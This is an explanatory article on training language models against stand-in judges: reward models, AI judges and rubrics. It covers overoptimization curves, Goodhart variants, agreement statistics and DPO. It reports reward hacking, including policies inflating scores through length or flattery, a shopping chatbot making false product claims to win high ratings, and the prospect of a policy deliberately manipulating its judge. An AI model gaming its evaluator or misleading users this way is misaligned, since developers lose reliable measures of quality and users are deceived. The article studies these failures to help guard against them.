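# Training AI against a stand-in for a judge who rules later

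## Final judges, stand-in judges and the training between them

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers shape it largely by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Ideally, the judge who gives the scores would be the person who eventually decides whether the work was good, such as the doctor who relies on a medical summary or the programmer who has to maintain a piece of code. These people are seldom available during training, so developers use a cheaper, faster judge instead.

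The *final judge* is the person, body or outcome whose verdict counts, but that verdict comes late, is rarely available or is expensive to get. The *stand-in judge* is faster and cheaper, and developers use its scores instead, either to train a model or to select among its answers. The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule for producing answers. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a glossary for the field, describes it as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt. Technical papers usually call the stand-in's score a "proxy reward", and they use "reward hacking" to mean that a policy's score rises without an improvement in what its developers wanted.

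### Why the final judge is absent

The most obvious obstacle to training against the final judge is the number of answers to grade. In *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), a study of how policies come to exploit AI judges, one training run takes 300 steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 answers per prompt. That is 76,800 answers, and the run is small by industry standards. By comparison, four software maintainers recruited by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, reviewed a total of 296 AI-written code changes for its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

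Human verdicts can be too expensive to collect even when nobody is training on them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted only to measure how far a stand-in drifts from human opinion, but did without human labels because measuring small effects at many points requires a great many. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes true preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe.

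Delay is a separate problem. Each training step changes the policy, so a verdict that arrives a week later applies to an older version. Spending more money can't speed up some verdicts, because they depend on future events, such as whether a customer regrets a purchase or a patient recovers.

### Five pairs of judges

| Stand-in judge | Final judge | What keeps the final judge out of training |
|---|---|---|
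| Reward model | Human raters | Far too many answers to rate by hand |
| AI judge | Experts in the subject | Expert time is scarce and expensive |
| Automated tests | Maintainers of the software | Every change needs a person to read it |
| On-the-spot rating | Later outcome | The outcome has not happened yet |
| Company audit | Regulator | The regulator looks rarely, and often afterwards |

A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to score answers. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's answers. An AI judge needs no new human labels, but Wang and colleagues point out that its scores reflect its own blind spots.

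AI judges often work from a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one prompt, and mark each criterion as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which the score is the total weight of the desirable criteria marked as met and the undesirable ones marked as absent, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with minus signs ignored. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining why, and minus 2 for naming an unsafe drug. An answer that gives the advice, leaves out the explanation and names no drug scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. If a generous judge credits an explanation that the answer only hints at, the score becomes 1.0, and training rewards the answer as much as one that explains the advice fully.

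The same judge can be final in one case and a stand-in in another. Human raters are the final judge when a reward model stands in for them, but a rater who scores a conversation as soon as it ends is a stand-in for what happens to the user later. The company audit differs from the other cases in the table because nobody runs a training algorithm against it. The pressure comes from selection instead, since a company can rework a model, or the way it presents the model, until the model passes.

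Judges of this sort are also used outside training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as the metrics researchers use to evaluate generated text, since both take in text and return a measure of its quality. Developers use metrics to find where a model is weak, whereas a reward model's output directly changes the model being trained, which can learn any mistake in that output.

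### How a score changes a model

The simplest method, *best-of-n* selection, does not change the model. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the stand-in scores highest. The stand-in has no influence when n is 1, and its scores affect the result more as n grows.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting its weights. In the version that starts from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Under the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model, with its scale set to 1), a one-point gap between two scores means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them without any human reading them, and an algorithm adjusts the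 policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook author Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on the subject that developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A newer algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or *GRPO*, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. For an answer with score $R_i$, the "advantage" is

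$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Answers with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative one less likely.

This can amplify a judge's mistakes. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge can only pass or fail each. If six pass, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.6. If only one passes, its advantage is about 2.6. So if the judge wrongly passes a single flawed answer on a hard prompt, where sound attempts fail, that answer gets more than four times the advantage of a passing answer on an easy prompt where six pass. Uniform leniency does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes any bonus that the judge adds to all eight answers. *RePO* (2025) notes that if all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

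*Optimization pressure* is how hard developers select or train answers for a high score from the stand-in. The usual gauge is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer x, and Q(x) is the starting policy's probability for the same answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in ten, they are 2.3 nats apart. For best-of-n, the distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000, and about 10 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues drew in their largest test.

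Some researchers treat the KL divergence as a budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how large that budget should be for a given amount of preference data. But KL is not a true distance, as Lambert acknowledged to a viewer of the course, since measuring from P to Q and from Q to P gives different numbers. More seriously, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, which makes KL a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

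### Three ways the stand-in can fail

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) expresses a judge's score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. Bias and noise behave very differently once training begins.

**Random error** mostly wastes effort. Suppose the stand-in's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for the score then raises true quality by a fixed share of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The score overstates the improvement, but selecting harder never makes the answers worse. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A reward model gives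 the same text the same score every time, so an error that looks random across many answers can become systematic for a policy that encounters it repeatedly.

Systematic flaws are more dangerous because training rewards them repeatedly. Gehrmann recalls that when researchers first trained text generators against metrics that counted overlapping words, the models produced text that scored well but did not read fluently. A preference for length is a subtler flaw. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons a reward model learned from, it may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as growth in the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

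**Ruling too early** is a failure even if the judge makes no mistake about the available evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution hears that one is available and gives the conversation a high rating. That rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that expectation. In this simulation, the facts already exist when the customer gives the rating, in a table that the chatbot can see but the customer cannot. A more careful rater could catch some false claims about a television. With a medical treatment or an investment, the outcome may not have happened yet, so no rater could check it.

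The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because extra ratings of the same kind average out random error, but they do not reduce a bias that the raters share or add information about the future.

### Overoptimization and overfitting

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which the stand-in's score still rises while the final judge's score falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and scores worse on new ones. That drop reveals overfitting, but an overoptimized policy shows no such drop in the stand-in's score. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy has truly become better at earning the stand-in's approval, even on prompts it has never seen.

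So setting some prompts aside, the standard precaution, does not help if the same stand-in grades them, and a different judge is needed to detect the problem. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a partial version of this check at Anthropic, where researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. This can expose quirks that one reward model picked up from its half of the data. But if the raters liked flattery, that preference would appear in both halves, and both reward models would reward it. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 had likewise looked good on the company's own metrics.

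Gao and colleagues make a less sharp distinction than Lambert does. They suggest treating overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the stand-in is the score on a finite set of examples and the goal is performance on everything else.

### When the final judge is another model

Most of the experimental evidence on this subject comes from studies without a real final judge. Because real final verdicts cost too much, researchers use a *gold judge*, a stronger model that takes the final judge's place. Gao and colleagues, who found that the gold judge's score rose and then fell, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead used the same model as both final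 judge and stand-in, but the stand-in's score included a bonus for a bias that the researchers had planted.

Such experiments directly show one model drifting from another, which can understate the real gap. If the two models share a blind spot, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores. Gao and colleagues name the correlation between reward models as a reason their setup might not carry over to the real world. Their design also leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what people want. As an example of this mismatch, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

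The error can also run the other way, if the gold judge marks down answers that experts would accept. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly answers this concern by arguing that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, so such a bias cannot explain a gap that widens during training. The argument holds for a bias that affects all answers equally, but not for a gold judge that marks down a style the policy is adopting.

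Mahmoud and colleagues compared their gold judge, a panel of three leading models from different companies, with human graders in medicine and science. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. Human graders agree with one another about as well, but the researchers still decline to call the panel ground truth.

Human verdicts are rarer. Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customer in their main experiments and added a study with real users. METR used working maintainers throughout and also tested them, by including 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already adopted. Without being told which changes these were, the maintainers accepted 68% of them.

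## Why a judge that usually agrees can still choose badly

Developers usually defend a stand-in judge by testing it on answers that people have already rated. A common measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, describes teams that see a correlation of about 0.5 and assume the judge is safe to optimize against. Written out, their argument has three steps:

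1. The judge agrees with people on a test set.
2. So the answers it scores highest are good answers.
3. So it is safe to train a model on its scores.

Each step needs an assumption that an agreement figure cannot supply.

### A judge that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are right. The judge passes 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, or 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones. It agrees with the truth 95% of the time, but nearly a third of the 140 answers it passes are wrong, because the policy wrote nine times as many wrong answers as right ones. A judge that rejected everything would still agree with the truth 90% of the time.

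Weather forecasting offers an early example of this problem. Viola (2026) recalls in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that John Finley's experimental tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

Suppose the judge passes 60% of one kind of wrong answer, such as answers that confidently claim to have been checked. The test set contained no such answers. Training rewards the policy for writing them, until they make up 500 of every 1,000 answers. In this example they replace other wrong answers, so the number of right answers stays the same.

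| Kind of answer | Written before training | Passed | Written after training | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong in ordinary ways | 900 | 45 | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong in the way the judge likes | 0 | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 1,000 | 415 |

The pass rate has risen from 14% to 41.5%, but the number of correct answers has not. The judge now grades only 675 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 67.5%, because it is applying the same standards to different answers.

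### Agreement with whom, and on which answers?

How closely a judge agrees with reference scores depends as much on the answers in the test set as on the judge. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and answers from five model set-ups, one of them deliberately bad. On answers from the other four, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Adding the bad answers raised the correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other answers apart.

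Those reference scores probably came from GPT-5, not human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with reference scores from GPT-5. The judge in Landesberg's study was the same version of GPT-5, so that study may partly measure how much one model's gradings differ from each other.

The choice of raters can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The ratings of an AI judge with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other crowdworkers', so they were not guessing. The experts,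 as a group, predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI judge did.

Narayanan does not claim that either group was right, and the groups worked under different conditions, since the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating. Still, a developer could truthfully report this judge's "agreement with humans" as either 0.55 or 0.04.

Raters within one group disagree too, and the usual way of handling this makes the judge look better than it is. Researchers average the ratings or take their median, measure the judge's agreement with this pooled rating, and compare the result with how well individual raters agree with one another. But pooling cancels much of the raters' individual error, so the judge is compared with a less noisy target than the raters are. Suppose each rating is the sum of a shared view and a personal error, and the two have equal variance.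 Two raters then have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but each has a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of six other raters. A judge exactly as good as one human would therefore score about 0.65 and appear better than the humans.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in tests of AI judges on software tasks. Six people had rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for each change. On the 200 messages that divided the raters most, GPT-4 scored 0.63 for agreement with the pooled ratings, while the raters scored 0.40 for agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the pooled ratings of the other five, the human score rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was small enough to be due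 to luck.

Looking only at contested items also makes a judge seem better than it is. Researchers pick these items because the raters disagreed on them, so the raters are bound to look inconsistent, and anyone whose ratings weren't used to pick the items looks steadier. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on contested code summaries, the human showed a larger "advantage" over the other raters than GPT-4-turbo did. Across all items, the best AI judges from the original studies scored below a fairly matched human in all nine comparisons, though one of the differences could have been chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

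### From agreement to a good top choice

Even with suitable raters and realistic answers, a high correlation can come from recognizing which prompts are hard rather than which answers are good. Most models answer some prompts well, and every model fails on others. A judge that can tell easy prompts from hard ones will therefore have a fairly high correlation, even if it cannot tell which of four answers to the same prompt is best.

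In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Removing those differences lowers the judge's correlation with the scores from 0.47 to 0.27. When Landesberg had the judge pick the best of four answers to each prompt, it captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect picks would have achieved over random ones.

A simple model accounts for most of that result. Suppose that, within a prompt, quality and scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ. An answer that scores *s* standard deviations above average is then, on average, ρ*s* standard deviations above average in quality. The judge therefore captures a fraction ρ of the possible gain, which here would be 27%. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs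 it compared. If the judge gives the same score to four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, it is picking among them at random.

In practice, the candidates often come from a single model. Landesberg tested this in a pilot, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the gold judge. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.29, so under the simple model the judge would have captured 29%. A test on 512 mathematics problems with known answers gave a more reliable result. The overall correlation there was 0.38, and 30% of the possible gain was captured.

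Correlation did help tell good judges from bad ones. When Landesberg compared five judges on about 500 prompts, ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by gain captured, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 and 69%) down to Llama-3.3-70B (0.31 and 19%). But correlation always made a judge look better than gain captured did, by an amount that depends on the mix of prompts.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that accurate scores are neither sufficient nor necessary for a good top choice. They study predictive models that replace laboratory experiments and other costly tests, but the mathematics applies to any score used to pick a winner. However close to perfect the scores are overall, the top-scoring candidate can be the worst one. For example, a judge could score a million answers correctly except for the worst, which it scores highest. Conversely,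 a judge whose scores are all wildly wrong will still pick the best answer if it keeps the answers in the right order.

Ma and Zhao also give the exact condition for reliable choices. A judge's pick is within a given tolerance of the best in every possible set of candidates if and only if the judge never ranks a candidate above one whose true value is higher by more than that tolerance.

Picking the highest score also tends to pick a lucky error. If the judge's errors average zero and have a typical size of σ, the expected overestimate for the winner among N candidates is at most

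$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

Ma and Zhao show that with normally distributed errors the overestimate can grow at this rate, so a better proof could improve only the constant. The bound grows slowly, rising by 73% from 10 candidates to 1,000 and by another 41% from 1,000 to a million. An inflated score need not mean a worse answer, as in Gao and colleagues' case of independent errors.

Rare but serious errors are more worrying. If a judge badly overrates 1% of candidates and chooses from 100 at a time, there can be a 63% chance that it picks an overrated one. Whether this happens depends on which candidates it overrates. In one test, Ma and Zhao knew every candidate's true value because each had been run. Two predictive models built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of the candidates. When they chose from 1,000 candidates at a time, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always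 did.

Viola approaches the problem from the other direction and asks how much a decision could lose, given only the published agreement figure. Suppose a judge chooses among K candidates on each of many tasks and puts a share A of the pairs in the right order, without ties. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average loss compared with the best choices can be as large as

$$(1-A)\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

When a judge chooses among five candidates and puts 95% of pairs in the right order, the average loss can still be 0.5, half the scale. Five candidates make ten pairs per task, so 95% accuracy allows one reversed pair in every two tasks. If one candidate succeeds and the other four fail, reversing the top pair makes the judge choose a candidate that fails, which loses everything on that task.

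Viola shows that with K candidates, a correlation *r* guarantees nothing unless 1 − *r*² is less than 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees nothing once there are 15 candidates. RewardBench 2, a benchmark meant to help developers pick a reward model, reports a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but with that many candidates, any correlation below 0.987 guarantees nothing. In four large collections of published results, 766 of 798 correlations were also too low to guarantee anything.

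These bounds describe the worst possible judge, whose few errors fall where they do the most harm. Real judges' errors rarely fall that way. In Viola's simulations with random errors, the worst-case loss for the given correlation was 31 to 180 times the actual loss. Still, some published judges chose badly when tested against real outcomes. One robot simulator had a correlation of 0.83 with trials on real robots. Using it to choose a controller for each task lowered success by 19.7 percentage points compared with the best choices, while using the best single controller for every task lowered it by 9.7 points.

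### From good choices to safe training

Unlike best-of-n selection, training changes the answers that the judge has to grade. A judge that chose well before training must therefore stay accurate on answers that its own scores helped produce. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge's accuracy fails all at once, while Gao and colleagues saw it fail gradually as the KL divergence grew. Landesberg's study doesn't test whether a judge stays accurate during training, because it uses a fixed judge and fixed answers.

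Higher accuracy on fixed answers does not guarantee a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using AI judges with rubrics. Some judges marked each criterion true or false, while others rated it from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. One of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its 0-to-10 ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false marks in all four settings, but training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

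The likely reason is that finer ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose answers all tie. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore provide more training signal if it gives the answers different ratings. Many of the differences between policies were small compared with the variation between training runs, and no human graded the answers. The study is a reason not to rank judges by accuracy alone, but it does not show that accuracy is unimportant.

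Zhang and colleagues also found that imperfect judges can be very useful for selecting answers. Choosing with their two judges beat taking a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points when choosing among 4 answers to 17.2 when choosing among 40. One of the judges came from the same model family as the final grader, so shared preferences may have helped it. Even so, the result is evidence that imperfect judges can do better than the worst cases described by the theorems.

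### Comparing whole systems

Overall agreement is much more useful for comparing the average quality of several systems. Errors that would make a judge pick the wrong one of four answers can largely cancel over thousands of prompts. If a judge's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average over 5,000 answers will typically be off by only about 0.004. Landesberg accepts this use of overall agreement and objects only to relying on it to choose among answers to the same prompt.

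Landesberg and Narayan tested the idea on five systems, with GPT-4.1-nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, as the gold judge. The cheap judge's raw scores ranked 91% of the pairs of systems correctly. This rose to 94% after they used a sample of GPT-5's scores to correct for the cheap judge's errors and for answer length. One of the systems was deliberately unhelpful and appeared in four of the ten pairs, which made the task easier. Even the corrected scores overrated that system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

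Adjusting the scores in this way can correct an average without improving individual choices. As Landesberg points out, any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same answer ranked first.

Averaging removes errors only if they do not favor one of the systems being compared, and training against a judge tends to create errors that favor the trained one. In the 1,000-answer example, the final judge would find 100 right answers both before and after training. But the stand-in's pass rate would rise from 14% to 41.5%, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the new version was far better.

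## How the gap grows as training presses harder on the stand-in

A stand-in that picks good answers today may pick bad ones after a few hundred more training steps, so developers need to know how far they can optimize against it. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically, in 2022. They optimized against stand-ins of different sizes and recorded the gold judge's scores as they gradually increased the optimization pressure.

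### The two curves

The 6-billion-parameter gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as better. The researchers trained stand-ins on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each stand-in, with either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

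Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. After best-of-n selection, the average gold score follows the curve

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d),$$

and after reinforcement learning it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

In both formulas, α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how strongly further pressure reduces them. The researchers fitted both numbers to their data, and the values depend on the stand-in and the method.

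Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives the same gold score as choosing from six, but takes more than 3,000 times the computation. With 24 million answers, the whole gain has disappeared. The stand-in's score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

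The third column of the table comes from the best-of-n formula, $\text{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. Each answer has a rank u, the share of the starting policy's answers that the stand-in scores lower. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers gives the formula.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for a yes or no.

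The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The formula can't be right at the start of training, because it gives an infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this defect, but those forms either predicted later scores less well or needed an extra parameter.

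The two methods look more alike when pressure is measured by the stand-in's score rather than by KL. On that measure, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two judges but reached a higher peak gold score.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

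These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can jump around. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small stand-in choosing from 10 answers picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold judge can be wrong too.

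### Why the first gains come cheaply

The early part of the curve follows from simple mathematics. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{t \times \text{score}}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When t is small, average quality changes in proportion to t, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to t², so quality grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

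Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked out the next term as well. If K is the KL divergence, the gain is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK.$$

Here A is √2 times the correlation between score and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. B depends mainly on the quality of answers with unusually high or low scores. When B is negative, the formula is the best-of-n curve written with different symbols. Two stand-ins with the same correlation have the same A but can have different B, so training against one may stop improving quality much sooner than training against the other.

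The final judges in this study were people who had rated summaries, translations and stories. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and used them to predict the gains on the other 70%, which was more accurate than using A alone. But they tested the formula only up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers uses about 0.19. Their result supports the shape of the curve near its start, with human judges, but they didn't test whether quality later falls.

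### What moves the peak

Training can press harder on a larger reward model before performance declines. In Gao and colleagues' tests, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by making the decline later and gentler.

More comparison data also helped, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged.

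The gap between stand-in and gold scores was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not make the stand-in safer to optimize against. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the stand-in's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The policy moved along the same gold curve and stopped earlier, much as if the researchers had ended training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

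Collecting fresh comparisons during training is more promising, at least on paper. Suppose a developer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across stages, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

Gao and colleagues derived this result from their curve but did not test it. It cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages, because the curve is not valid at very small distances.

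### Four causes of the decline

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret the two curves.

Selecting for lucky errors in the score is called "regressional" Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

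Independent, normally distributed noise alone would not have made the gold scores fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different form or there was another cause.

How the stand-in's errors are distributed can matter a great deal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a score that is the sum of true quality and an error. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest-scoring answers owe their scores mainly to huge errors. Among those answers, a higher score can even go with lower quality.

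A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and training can push the policy outside that range. For example, if the reward model rewards length without limit, the policy can learn to write answers longer than any the reward model learned from. *Embedded Agency* points out that this "extremal" failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

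Long answers may be better on average only because well-informed writers have more to say. If so, a policy that adds words without adding information raises its score but not the quality of its answers. This "causal" failure would look much like noise in the curves.

The policy might deliberately manipulate its judge, which is the "adversarial" case. Gao and colleagues did not expect their curves to capture this, because they considered their 2022 models too weak to do it. They cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

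In their interpretation, noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the stand-in's score from the start, and unfamiliar extremes account for most of β, the term that eventually lowers the gold score. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the causes separately.

Calculations in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) lend some support to the emphasis on extremes. When a simulated stand-in ranked the very best answers in reverse order, its results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapsed as the divergence grew. A stand-in that ranked the top tenth of answers correctly but misjudged all the others soon came close to the best possible results. Under strong optimization, mistakes about mediocre answers hardly matter because those answers no longer get picked.

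### Other possible shapes

Selecting harder with an imperfect stand-in does not always make average quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a stand-in that overrates every answer equally, so harder selection never lowers average quality.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the pressure increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So if the final judge reports a decline from the first measurement onward, a developer can't assume that quality rose before that measurement.

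### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, relative to the starting policy, and the rejected one less likely. The problem may still occur with these methods, even though they have no separate stand-in to exploit.

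In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 served as the gold judge, comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The runs with the loosest limits on KL did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

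The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d did about as well. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. In DPO the policy serves as its own reward model, so this pattern is consistent with the earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more pressure.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that don't appear in the comparisons. Suppose there are three answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B satisfies DPO's objective perfectly, but so does one that always gives answer C, which nobody has judged.

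DPO can also use fresh comparisons from an AI judge during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this on creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. It measured quality in Elo points, as in chess ratings. Policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training when the AI judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when it reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons.

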